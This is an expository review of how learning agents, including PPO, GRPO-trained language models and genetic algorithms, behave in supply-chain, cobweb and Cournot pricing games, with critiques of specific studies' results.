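Evans and Ganesh use data from an experiment in which 30 university students played 30 rounds in random pairs. Random pairing made it hard to punish a particular rival, so threats and gains from cooperation probably don't explain the students' choices. The students most often requested between 60 and 80. Agents trained with standard PPO learned to ask for 100, so their error was 0.33, the same as the equilibrium's. The fitted limited-skill model had an error of 0.02.

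This result supports the limited-skill model more convincingly than the Cournot results do. If the 100 possible requests were counted separately, no prediction could have an error above about 0.14, so Evans and Ganesh must have grouped them into bands. If there were ten bands, with half of the requests between 60 and 80 and the rest spread evenly, random choice would have an error of about 0.075, well above 0.02.

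The students may have reasoned only one or two steps ahead, since 62.5 is the best reply to an honest request and 78 is the best reply to 62.5. Or they may have made random errors, as in a quantal response equilibrium. Under either explanation, low requests encourage other low requests. For example, the best reply to a request for 70 is 87.5.

The equilibrium is a poor prediction here, but a retailer would have done well to follow it. Against a rival that asks for 70, a retailer that asks for 100 earns 244, which is only 6 less than the maximum and 19 more than it would earn by asking for 70.

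### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

A supplier that treated two requests for 100 as actual demand would think demand was twice its true level. Rationing is one of several causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders fluctuate more the further up a supply chain they are.

The standard demonstration is the beer game, which dates from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory sit in that order along the chain, and each decides every week how much to order from the next firm up (the factory orders its own production). Only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the version that Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) use in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, an order takes a week to arrive and the goods take another two. Each firm pays 0.50 a week for every case in stock and 1.00 for every case it owes. Customers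 buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

Sensible-looking rules can turn this small change into a large swing. Suppose each firm wants enough cases in stock and on order to cover forecast demand for four weeks (the three-week delay plus the week until its next order), and moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards the latest order it received.

When customers first buy 8 cases instead of 4, the retailer's forecast rises by 1 and its target by 4, so it orders 8 + 4 = 12. The wholesaler sees orders rise from 4 to 12, raises its forecast by 2 and its target by 8, and orders 20. By the same rule, the distributor orders 36 and the factory 68. An increase of 4 cases in customer demand therefore raises the factory's order by 64.

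People do badly at this game. In John Sterman's 1989 experiment, teams' costs averaged about ten times the benchmark, largely because players took too little account of goods they had ordered but not yet received. Long and colleagues cite later work by Croson and Donohue, who found the same neglect and observed a bullwhip effect even after removing its usual operational causes.

### The optimum is not the equilibrium

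The usual benchmark for low total cost is a base-stock rule. A firm adds its stock on hand to the goods on order, subtracts what it owes, and orders enough to bring the result up to a fixed target. Because the target doesn't move, each firm passes on the orders it receives, and the swings in orders don't grow. Clark and Scarf proved in 1960 that rules of this kind minimise total cost in a line of firms under certain conditions, one of which is that shortages are penalised only at the customer's end. The beer game penalises shortages at every firm, so a well-chosen base-stock rule is a strong benchmark there but not a proven optimum.

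The optimum also assumes that everyone wants to reduce the chain's total cost, which is the goal players normally receive. Firms that care only about their own costs may choose differently. Suppose a wholesaler considers stocking one more case. If nobody needs it, the case costs the wholesaler 0.50. If the wholesaler runs short without it, the shortage costs the wholesaler 1.00, and costs the retailer another 1.00 if a customer is waiting for that case. A self-interested wholesaler stocks the case if the chance of needing it is above one third, while the threshold for the chain as a whole is one fifth.

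Self-interested firms can therefore be in equilibrium even when the chain's total cost is higher than necessary. A chain with a low total cost may also not be in equilibrium, because one firm might save money by holding less stock.

### Shared and individual rewards

*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, by Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari, Snyder and Takáč, is the best-known early work on learning in this game and first circulated in 2017. They treated the game as fully cooperative and adjusted each learner's reward to reflect the whole team's costs. A learner whose teammates followed base-stock rules ordered almost optimally. When the teammates ordered more like people, the learner did better than a base-stock rule would have in its place. In both cases the teammates used fixed rules, so these results don't show what happens when all four firms learn at once.

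Long and colleagues trained all four agents together using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. The agents play a group of games, and GRPO compares the cost that follows each order with the average for the same firm in the same week across the group. Orders followed by lower costs than average become more likely. The agents were copies of Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, trained on randomly generated demand.

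Over 30 test games of 25 weeks, training reduced the average total cost from 1,585 to 952 and the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. These agents shared one model, which learned from all four firms' experience. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

They conclude that learning needs feedback from the whole system, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. They tried both total cost and each firm's own cost as the reward for the shared model, and the main results use own cost because it performed best. Both the successful and the unsuccessful agents were therefore rewarded for reducing their own firm's cost. The difference was that the successful agents shared a model, which also let it learn from four firms' worth of experience.

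Individual rewards may work better because they are less noisy. The chain's total cost depends on about 100 orders in a 25-week game, so it gives little information about any one of them. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2025) reports that a 2022 study by Liu, Hu, Peng and Yang also found that policy-gradient agents managed inventory better when their rewards were more selfish.

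Self-interested agents can also learn to help each other. In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) placed four actor-critic agents along a simulated supply line with no prices or order quantities. Each agent earned a reward only for items processed at its own station, and repairing a broken station took two agents. The agents learned to repair each other's stations. When an agent that had never learned to help took over the third station, the fourth agent stopped helping it.

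Bakker and colleagues interpret this as tit-for-tat, which would be rare evidence of policy-gradient agents enforcing cooperation, but there is a simpler explanation. The fourth agent repairs the third station to get items to process, and it can't use those items while its own station is broken. It would therefore stop helping even if it had not learned to punish anyone.

### How much the same chain varies between runs

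Long and colleagues also ran each untrained language model through the same 25-week game 30 times. The table compares the models with the student teams that played for 25 weeks. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

| Players | Games | Mean cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 6 | 6,239 | 14,755 | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
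| GPT-5 mini | 30 | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 30 | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained | 30 | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The student figures come from the individual team costs that Long and colleagues list, excluding one team whose cost was 79,879. They report a slightly higher mean of 6,739. The students' variation isn't directly comparable with the models' because each team had different people.

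A few teams with very high costs also raise the student mean above the median. In the 20-week version, GPT-5 mini's mean cost of 2,142 was a third below the student mean of 3,207 but above the median team's 1,735.

The models' orders for a given week differed between repeated games, even though customers bought the same amounts in every run. Long and colleagues call this variation the agent bullwhip, to distinguish it from the ordinary bullwhip effect, which concerns how much a firm's orders change from week to week within one game. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders were similar across runs, but the differences were larger for firms further up the chain and grew as the weeks passed. They appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week.

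The paper uses a simplified model to show how small inconsistencies grow. In this model, if the firms use the forecasting rule from the earlier example and each firm's target also varies randomly with a standard deviation of one case, the factory's orders have a standard deviation of at least 14 cases. This probably overstates the problem, because the model allows negative orders.

Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers before each order didn't make the supply chain noticeably more stable. Long and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the models' ordering policy, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. But those flaws alone would produce the same failure every time, so the orders must still have been partly random after the vote. That could happen if the answers were spread over many quantities, with none clearly the most common.

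Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand was more effective. It cut untrained Qwen's mean cost by 22% and its variation from 26% to 12%, about as low as training achieved. The cap requires some knowledge of future demand, which real firms may not have.

It is also unclear which benchmark the untrained models should meet. The sample instructions told the retailer to minimise "your total supply chain costs", which could mean its own costs or the whole chain's, and the two readings lead to different amounts of stock.

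### When the firms also set prices

In Wang and colleagues' market, a factory sells to a retailer for 30 months. Each month, both firms choose an order of up to 20 units and a price of up to 6. Customers buy an average of 10 units a month when demand is high and 2 when it is low. The retailer pays a penalty of 140 for each unit it is short, and the factory pays 70.

Customers buy the same amount whatever the price, so the retailer should always charge 6. The firms choose at the same time, so the factory can't lose orders in the current month by charging more, and it should charge 6 too. The retailer then makes nothing on each sale and still has to pay for storage, but it keeps buying because running short would cost far more. In the one-shot equilibrium, the factory therefore takes the whole margin on each sale at either level of demand.

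The table shows what happened when the two firms had separate policies and each saw only its own stock and orders.

| Demand | Method | Factory's profit | Retailer's profit | Factory's average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SAC | 1,497 | 394 | 5.54 |
| High | PPO | 1,260 | 494 | 4.55 |
| Low | SAC | 93 | 131 | 3.08 |
| Low | PPO | 64 | 144 | 3.69 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the factory controls the chain when demand is high and the retailer controls it when demand is low. One possible reason is that the retailer can store 19 units, which last less than two months at high demand but more than nine months at low demand. When demand is low, the retailer could therefore wait to buy until the factory lowers its price.

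However, the factory may not have learned to set prices when demand was low. The SAC factory's prices were scattered across the whole range from 0 to 6 and averaged 3.08, close to the average of 3 that uniformly random prices would give. Raising the price by 1 earns the factory only about 2 more a month at low demand, compared with 10 at high demand, so the benefit is easier to miss among the penalties for running short. SAC's reward for randomness also carries more weight when profits are small, unless training adjusts for it.

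Wang and colleagues also trained a single policy with full information to choose both firms' orders and prices, as if the firms had merged. It earned 2,406 at high demand and 2,385 at low demand when trained with SAC, and 1,271 and 1,505 with PPO. They attribute the single policy's advantage at low demand to its higher prices.

These profits can't be correct for the market described. Customers who buy 2 units a month at a price of at most 6 spend no more than about 360 over 30 months. Even at high demand the limit is about 1,800, and the separately trained SAC firms also exceed it, with a total profit of 1,891. The factory's price can't explain a higher combined profit either, because the retailer pays whatever the factory receives. The study therefore doesn't establish that joint training is more profitable, and its price data are more reliable than its profit data as evidence of who had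 power.

In another version, each firm also paid a penalty when the other ran short. Prices and stocks changed little. At low demand, total reward for the separate SAC firms fell from 224 to 156, but the lower figure includes the penalty, so it doesn't show whether their actual profits fell.

### How to tell whether a chain is near equilibrium

The rationing game is simple enough to check by hand. If both retailers ask for 70, either could raise its profit from 225 to about 250 by asking for 87 or 88 while the other stays at 70, so they aren't in equilibrium. If both ask for 100, neither can gain by changing its order.

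In the beer game, researchers could freeze three trained firms and retrain the fourth to minimise its own cost, doing this for each firm in turn. If none of the four saves much, the chain is probably near an equilibrium. Researchers should run this test over many demand patterns and analyse the final weeks separately, because goods ordered in the last three weeks arrive too late to help the firm that ordered them. They should also compare the chain's total cost with that of the best base-stock rule. If the chain costs much more than this benchmark but no firm can save money by changing alone, the chain is in an inefficient equilibrium. If total cost is low but one firm could save a lot, cooperation depends on that firm keeping a policy that a self-interested owner would want to retrain.

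Experimenters could test whether shared rewards matter by training separate models, once on total cost and once on each agent's own cost, and then doing the same with a shared model. The separate models should play four times as many games, so that each learns from as many orders as the shared model does.

In the priced chain, a forced-deviation test would distinguish the two explanations for the retailer's gains at low demand. The experimenters would fix the factory's price at 6 for a year and watch the retailer's orders. If the retailer runs down its stock and buys again only when the price falls, its power comes from being able to wait. If it keeps ordering as before, the factory could have charged 6 all along.

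## Forecasting and producing in cobweb markets

Like firms in the beer game, cobweb producers commit early, choosing their output before they know the price. When they forecast a high price, they produce more, which pushes the price down. Economists call this negative feedback. Much of the research is about whether producers can learn to forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts.

### The stability condition

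The simplest forecast, which economists call naive, is that the price will be the same as last period. Suppose all producers raise their forecasts by 1. They produce more, and the price falls until buyers take the extra goods. Let f be the resulting change in the price. It equals the slope of the supply curve divided by the slope of the demand curve, and it is negative because demand slopes down.

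Under naive forecasting, a price 1 above equilibrium leads to a deviation of f in the next period, then f², and so on. Prices therefore settle if f lies between −1 and 1. If f is below −1, any small disturbance grows. This is the cobweb theorem, which Mordecai Ezekiel set out in 1938.

Naive producers in a cycle expect a high price just before every low one, and sensible producers would notice. John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations instead assumes that forecasts equal the average price that the available information implies. In the cobweb model, only the price at which supply equals demand satisfies this assumption. With rational expectations, the market reaches this price at once and moves only when an unpredictable shock hits, however steep the supply curve is. The theory's weakness is that producers seem to need to know the supply and demand curves.

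### A market with six forecasters

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003), in *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, tested whether people find this price without that knowledge. Six participants at a time forecast the price for 50 rounds, and a computer turned each forecast into output. In the most unstable version, each producer supplies

tanh(2 × (forecast − 6)) + 1

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, so output lies between 0 and 2 units. Buyers demand 13.8 − 1.5 × price, which gives

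price = (13.8 − total output) / 1.5 + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.25. If all six producers forecast a price of 5.91, each makes 0.82 units and the price averages 5.91, so 5.91 is the rational-expectations price. Near this price, total output rises by about 11.6 units when every forecast rises by 1. Dividing by 1.5 and changing the sign gives f = −7.75, far outside the stable range.

The table shows two groups of forecasters without noise, both starting at 6. One group makes naive forecasts, and the other forecasts the average of all past prices.

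| Round | Naive forecast | Price | Averaging forecast | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.20 | 6.00 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 8.89 | 5.20 | 8.89 |
| 3 | 8.89 | 1.20 | 7.04 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 9.20 | 5.14 | 8.96 |
| 5 | 9.20 | 1.20 | 6.09 | 4.48 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 9.20 | 5.77 | 6.93 |
| 7 | 9.20 | 1.20 | 5.96 | 5.50 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 9.20 | 5.90 | 6.02 |
| 9 | 9.20 | 1.20 | 5.91 | 5.90 |

The naive group eventually alternates forever between full output and almost none. The averaging group reaches the rational-expectations price within nine rounds, without any information about supply or demand.

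### When learning reaches rational expectations

Averaging works because each new price moves the forecast less than the one before. Consider adaptive expectations, a rule that moves the forecast a fixed fraction w of the way towards the latest price. Near equilibrium, this rule multiplies the forecast's error each round by

1 − w × (1 − f)

which is 1 − 8.75w in this market. The error shrinks if w is below about 0.23. Naive forecasting is the case w = 1. An average gives the newest of n prices a weight of 1/n, which falls below 0.23 at the fifth price, and the forecasts in the table start closing in on 5.91 at that point.

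In 1989, Marcet and Sargent studied a more general kind of learning, in which agents estimate a forecasting rule by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, while their own forecasts affect the data. Rawat summarises the condition for convergence in a market with a single feedback coefficient f as f being below 1. Negative feedback always satisfies this, so least-squares learners can reach the rational-expectations price even when naive forecasters can't. The result applies to learners that start near the equilibrium and give each new observation less weight than the last.

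Producers might also try to work out the price by reasoning, which economists call eductive learning. A producer who expects the others to be off by 1 should expect the price to be off by f, and a producer who expects everyone to reason that way should expect it to be off by f². This works only when f lies between −1 and 1, so it fails in the market above, where simple averaging succeeds. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, based an experiment on the difference between the two conditions.

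### When switching between rules causes cycles

Brock and Hommes showed in 1997 that sensible choices between forecasting rules can keep a market unstable. Producers in their model can forecast naively for free or pay for an exact forecast that accounts for the naive producers' errors. Most producers choose the rule that has recently earned more after costs.

Suppose a share n of the producers in a market with f = −7.75 buys the exact forecast. Each round then multiplies the price's distance from equilibrium by

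−7.75 × (1 − n) / (1 + 7.75n)

so prices settle down only if n is above 44%. Close to equilibrium, naive forecasts are almost as good as exact ones, and producers stop paying. Once n falls below 44%, the swings grow until naive forecasts become so bad that the exact forecast is worth its cost. Producers buy it again, the market calms down and the cycle restarts.

The logit rule determines the shares, so close to equilibrium slightly fewer than half of producers buy the exact forecast if they respond weakly to profit differences. The share falls as they respond more strongly. This market therefore becomes less stable when producers are quicker to adopt the better rule, and prices can become chaotic. If producers could also use the average of past prices for free, they would have less reason to return to naive forecasts.

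### What people did

Hommes and colleagues ran three versions of the market that differed only in how steeply supply rose with the forecast. Each version had 36 participants in six separate markets. Participants knew that supply and demand determined the price, but not that their own forecasts affected it. The table gives the range across the six markets over all 50 rounds. The last column is calculated from the market's formulas, assuming forecasters pick numbers uniformly at random from 0 to 10.

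| f | Rational-expectations price | Participants' average price | Participants' price variance | Variance with random forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.87 | 5.57 | 5.60 to 5.69 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.94 |
| −1.96 | 5.73 | 5.76 to 5.95 | 0.46 to 0.80 | 1.77 |
| −7.75 | 5.91 | 5.78 to 6.07 | 1.56 to 4.23 | 2.54 |

With rational expectations, the price variance would be 0.25 in every version. In the stable version, the variance came close to this, and in the last 25 rounds the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the least stable version, the average price was about right but the variance was 6 to 17 times too high. It fell over time in five of the six markets but stayed significantly too high in all six.

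The swings were irregular, unlike the cycles that naive forecasting produces. Past prices were almost no help in predicting the next one, so participants had no obvious pattern to exploit. Arango (2008), in *Asymmetric commodity cycles*, notes that the predicted cycles also did not appear in earlier cobweb experiments, although random fluctuations persisted.

Participants in the least stable version earned an average of 29,840 points, less than half of the 61,242 they would have earned with rational expectations. In a simulation by Hommes and colleagues, forecasters who all used adaptive expectations with w = 0.2 earned 37,950.

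### Accuracy is a different goal from profit

Participants earned

1300 − 260 × (price − forecast)²

points per round, or nothing if the forecast was off by more than about 2.24. The PPO agents that Evans and Ganesh later trained in this market received the same reward. They forecast prices but never chose output to raise their profits.

Near equilibrium, a forecaster who raises their forecast by 0.10 lowers the price by about 0.13. Forecasters who earn points for accuracy have no reason to push the price up, and each does best when the average price equals their forecast. In a Nash equilibrium, all six must therefore forecast the same price, 5.91. This also maximises their total reward, so, as in the rationing game, they have nothing to gain from colluding.

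Paying the same six producers their profits creates a different game. Their marginal costs follow from the supply curve, because a producer that takes the price as given increases output until marginal cost equals the expected price. At output q, marginal cost is 6 + ½ tanh⁻¹(q − 1). The table compares three outcomes, ignoring fixed costs and noise.

| Outcome | Output per producer | Price | Profit per producer |
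|---|---|---|---|
| Producers take the price as given | 0.82 | 5.91 | 0.26 |
| One-shot equilibrium | 0.72 | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 0.44 | 7.44 | 0.90 |

In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, each profit-seeking producer holds back some output because it knows that producing more would lower the price. The Nash price is therefore higher than the rational-expectations price, which is the competitive benchmark for forecasters. An experimenter who rewarded agents with their profits but used the rational-expectations price of 5.91 as the benchmark could mistake ordinary Nash play for collusion.

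Producers might also stay at 5.91 because they never discover their power over the price. Rawat describes a general version of this problem called Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which agents settle on the best-fitting version of a wrong model. If all six producers believe that they can't affect the price and each makes 0.82 units, the price averages 5.91, as they expect, and they would discover their mistake only by varying their output.

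Errors in forecasting and in choosing quantities can also occur separately. In an experimental asset market, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz found that poor forecasts and poor trading decisions each made prices less stable.

### PPO and the limited-skill model

Evans and Ganesh used only the least stable version of the market. Standard PPO agents produced prices close to the rational-expectations distribution. The average price was about right, and prices varied much less than the participants' prices did. In *ADAGE*, Evans and colleagues trained PPO agents in the same market with the same reward. These agents saw the latest price, the average past price and the average of their own forecasts, so they could in principle have learned either naive forecasting or averaging.

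The reward helps explain why PPO did well in a market where naive forecasting fails. For a memoryless agent that learns only its average forecast, the expected policy gradient near equilibrium is proportional to the price minus the forecast. A small update therefore moves the forecast part of the way towards the price, as adaptive expectations do. PPO has many other features, but the steep supply curve need not destabilise it if it learns slowly. Large updates could still produce cycles, as they do in Cournot markets.

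The limited-skill model, which penalises agents for departing from random choice, reproduced the average and the wide spread of the participants' prices. Evans and Ganesh conclude that limited reasoning explains the excess volatility.

The price distribution is a weak test of this explanation, because a model could match the average and spread of prices while describing the participants' reasoning badly. Completely random forecasts would give an average price of 6.0 and a variance of 2.54, close to the participants' average of 5.93 and within-market variance of 2.62. But participants weren't guessing at random, since random forecasters would have earned only about 14,000 points, less than half of what participants earned.

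Independent mistakes also can't explain the most volatile markets. Each producer's output lies between 0 and 2, so its variance can't exceed 1. If six producers made independent errors, the price variance could be at most 6/1.5² + 0.25, or 2.92. Two of the six markets had variances above 4. Participants in those markets must have tended to raise or lower their forecasts together, probably because they were reacting to the same past prices. The limited-skill agents also see past prices, but comparing price distributions doesn't test whether they react to those prices as people do.

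The fitted penalty is also hard to interpret. Evans and Ganesh tried average strengths of up to 10. A strength of 10 applied directly to the points in the reward formula would have limited the standard deviation of forecasts to at most 0.14, and independent errors of that size would have given prices a variance below 0.5. Evans and Ganesh presumably rescaled the rewards, so anyone reusing the fitted values would need to know the scale.

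The other two versions of the market offer a much better test, because random forecasts would give variances of 0.94 and 1.77 there, more than twice what participants produced. Researchers could fit the limited-skill model to the least stable market and use it unchanged to predict the other two. If people reason as the model assumes, the predicted variance should fall to about 0.35 in the stable market.

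### Language models as forecasters

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave a similar forecasting task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study copied a 2009 experiment in which groups of six people forecast prices for 50 rounds. In the negative-feedback market, a simplified cobweb, the price was

20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

In the positive-feedback market, which resembles a stock market, it was

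20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise

Both markets have a rational-expectations price of 60. In the stock-like market, however, a high forecast leads to a high price, so the forecast seems correct.

People in the negative-feedback market typically reached 60 within ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25. With positive feedback, people often followed trends, and prices could drift away from 60 for long periods. GPT-3.5 produced even longer swings, including a bubble, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. Like people, both models followed trends under positive feedback but mostly not under negative feedback.

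All agents received the full price history, but GPT-4 converged in both markets only when it was also given its own reasoning from the previous three or five rounds. With reasoning from just the previous round, it converged in neither. The models' strategies varied less than people's, which limits their use as substitutes for a varied population.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues interpret the models' behaviour as bounded rationality and, in the negative-feedback market, as partly naive. Pure naive forecasting is too slow to explain the results. With f at about −0.95, it would need about 60 rounds to reduce an error of 20 to 1, so even GPT-3.5 must have corrected its forecasts more effectively than that.

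Slow convergence under positive feedback isn't clear evidence of irrationality. The coefficient of 20/21 barely satisfies Marcet and Sargent's condition for convergence, so a group that forecast the average of past prices would still have about 80% of its initial error after 50 rounds.

This negative-feedback market is about as stable as the easiest version that Hommes and colleagues used, so the study does not show how language models would behave at f = −7.75. It also used models from late 2023, which are several generations old.

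### The missing policy-gradient experiment

There is very little policy-gradient evidence on cobweb markets. Both PPO studies involved Evans and Ganesh, used a single version of one market, and rewarded agents for accuracy. Rawat's survey sets up a cobweb problem in which agents earn profits, and three of its nine methods are policy-gradient learners that train on a learned model of the market. But the problem has only one producer, so no agent has to predict what others will do.

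A decisive study would train the same PPO agents with each reward, accuracy and profit, at all three supply slopes. It would also vary the learning rate, because gradient learning should need much smaller steps to converge at f = −7.75 than at f = −0.87. If forecasters converge at low learning rates but cycle at high ones, the instability comes from the speed of learning.

Shi and Zhang's theorem suggests that memoryless producers that earn profits should end up with an average price near 6.33 in the least stable market, since demand is linear and marginal cost rises with output. An average near 5.91 would mean that they had not learned to use their influence on the price. If agents with memory settled well above 6.33 while memoryless agents did not, forcing one producer to increase its output would test whether the others punish the increase.

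The experimenters should also repeat the runs with 60 producers and ten times the demand. The rational-expectations price would still be 5.91, but the one-shot equilibrium price would fall to 5.96, because each producer would have little influence on the price. If prices stayed near 6.33, market power couldn't be the reason.

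## How training partners and population make-up change behaviour

Producers can settle at either the competitive price or the Nash price, depending on whose results they learn from. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate output levels, copies the more profitable ones more often and occasionally alters some at random. Firms in a Cournot market approached the competitive outcome when they all shared one pool, and so copied successful rivals, but approached the Nash equilibrium when each had its own pool and learned from its own record.

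### Earning more than a rival

The duopoly with a price of 2.4 minus 0.04 times total output shows why.

| Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.80 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 22 and 20 | 0.72 | 15.84 | 14.40 |
| 22 and 22 | 0.64 | 14.08 | 14.08 |
| 24 and 22 | 0.56 | 13.44 | 12.32 |
| 28 and 30 | 0.08 | 2.24 | 2.40 |

If firm 1 raises its output from 20 to 22, its profit falls by 0.16, while firm 2's falls by 1.60. Firms that copy whoever earned most will then copy firm 1. Both firms sell at the same price and have no costs, so the one that produces more earns more as long as the price is above zero, and copying pushes both towards 30. A firm that cuts back from 30 to 28 helps its rival more than itself, so nobody copies it. Vriend calls this the spite effect, a term from evolutionary biology for behaviour that harms the animal but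 harms others more.

A firm that looks only at its own record sees that 20 earned 16 and 22 earned 15.84, and it goes back to 20.

However, individual learning isn't enough to reach the Nash equilibrium. Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, recall that Arifovic's 1994 genetic algorithms reached the competitive outcome under both social and individual learning. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, trace the difference from Vriend's results to how firms score candidate outputs. Arifovic's firms calculated what each candidate would have earned at last period's price. At a price of 0.80, an output of 22 seems to earn 17.60 and an output of 30 seems to earn 24, because the calculation ignores how the extra output would lower the price. Vriend's firms scored candidates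 by the profits they actually earned, which include that fall in price. In the six-producer cobweb market, the same difference in scoring would account for the gap between the rational-expectations price of 5.91 and the one-shot equilibrium price of 6.33.

Vallee and Yildizoglu also simulated 20 firms in a market with a Nash price of 82.1 and a competitive price of 74.2. Firms that scored candidates at last period's price quickly reached the competitive price. Firms that used realised profits approached the Nash price if they played their candidates for 50 or 100 rounds before revising the pool, but had difficulty doing so if they revised it after every round. All the starting outputs lay between the two benchmarks or within about 1% of them, so the simulations show which of the two nearby outcomes firms move towards, but not whether they would reach it from further away.

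*Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (2009) reports a contrary result, in which the social versions of two algorithms are the ones that reach Nash equilibrium. In these versions, each player keeps its own pool of candidates but also draws on the other players' pools. This result could fit the same explanation if each candidate is scored over many rounds against varied rivals, because it must then earn a high average profit, not just beat its rivals in a single round.

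### One shared network or several

Many programmers use parameter sharing, in which every agent runs the same neural network and each update pools all the agents' experience. This resembles Vriend's shared pool only for some ways of scoring the agents, and the parallel is an inference.

Suppose two competing firms each choose how much to produce by sampling from the same normal distribution, and learn its mean by policy gradient. The mean at which learning stops can be derived from the profit formula.

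| What the shared policy learns from | The firms' random draws | Output per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own profit | Independent | 20 |
| Own profit minus the two firms' average that round | Independent | 30 |
| The two firms' total profit | Independent | 15 |
| Each firm's own profit | Identical | 15 |

Pooling experience therefore doesn't move the firms away from Nash by itself. The spite effect appears when the programmer subtracts the average profit of the firms in the same market. Because this average depends on the agent's own action, subtracting it changes the expected gradient, which a true baseline would not do. When each firm produces 20 units, one more unit barely changes a firm's own profit but lowers its rival's by about 0.80, so the firm's profit rises by about 0.40 relative to the average. GRPO, the method used in the beer game, avoids this effect because it compares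 the same firm across separate games.

Identical draws have the opposite effect. Each firm then always sees its rival make the same choice it does, which is probably what happened when the two UCB agents kept prices near the ceiling.

The beer-game comparison between one shared model and four separate ones can't test any of this, because the amount of experience also differed.

### What a language model learns from its training rival

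Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, kept the learner and the market fixed and changed the rival. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with GRPO in the logit duopoly, where a unit costs 1, the Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.925. They paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, cloned the running market, and forced one firm in the clone to cut its price by 10% for one round. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference between them came from the cut.

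| Training rival | Price against a copy | Profit relative to Nash | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 1.50 | 1.05 | None |
| A program that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | None |
| A program that often undercuts | 2.00 | 1.49 | All of it |

The figures come from the first training run, or seed, of each kind. In self-play, the agent learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, whatever its rival did. This happens to be close to the Nash price in the original currency units. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, the agent still added half a unit to a cost of 10, while the Nash price rose to 14.73.

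The agent trained against a price-copier learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because the copier matches every cut. But the copier never cuts first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. When two such agents meet, both charge 2.00 and neither would punish the other for cutting its price. A 10% cut gains 39% of one round's Nash profit. All three seeds ended this way.

The undercutting rival prices 10–25% below the joint-profit price in about half of all rounds. The agent learned to match these cuts and, as a side effect, punished price cuts when it later played against its own copy. After a forced cut from 2.00 to 1.80, the firm that cut its price had a net loss equal to 18% of one round's Nash profit. The demand formula gives the same figure if that firm returns to 2.00 for one round while its rival charges 1.80, and both then charge 1.80 for the remaining seven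 rounds.

This enforcement is weak. Two copies that both charge 2.00 are above the price that maximises their joint profit, so a copy that cuts its price by 5% earns more even if the other matches the cut. Only four of nine seeds produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. The 95% interval for that share is 14% to 79%. In two other seeds, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Among other language models trained against the same rival, three of nine pairs enforced high prices.

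PPO gave a similar result. All three seeds trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices, though one passed the test only narrowly and failed when Tran and Yu repeated it. Policy-gradient agents can therefore learn to punish price cuts, but in these experiments they did so only when trained against a rival that systematically undercut them. No self-play run learned to punish, because a copy of the agent never undercut systematically.

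The undercutting rival had a weakness that no language model discovered unaided. If the agent started a price war by charging at least 0.10 less than both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price, the rival stopped undercutting for ten rounds. Each of the nine agents tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses. When Tran and Yu forced the agent to do it in one response in ten, it learned the tactic in all four seeds, but in three of them it mostly used the tactic only in situations like those in which they had forced it. Tabular Q-learning discovered the tactic unaided in 49 of 50 runs with about 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount.

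### Choosing the algorithm

In practice, a program's rivals also have owners who choose their settings. Carissimo and colleagues simulated a design game in which two owners make these choices. In its only equilibrium, both choose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278, and prices are slightly above the competitive level. At that exploration rate, each program charges a random price in more than a quarter of rounds.

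Joint profits are highest when the two programs have different settings. One learns fast, explores often and gives future profits a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little, gives most weight to present profits and earns more. An owner is unlikely to choose the less profitable role, which supports the conclusion of Carissimo and colleagues that high prices require joint design.

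They also propose treating steady, noise-free prices as a sign that the owners didn't choose their settings independently. That inference is weak if a firm can train its software in a simulation, because the software then has little need to explore in the real market.

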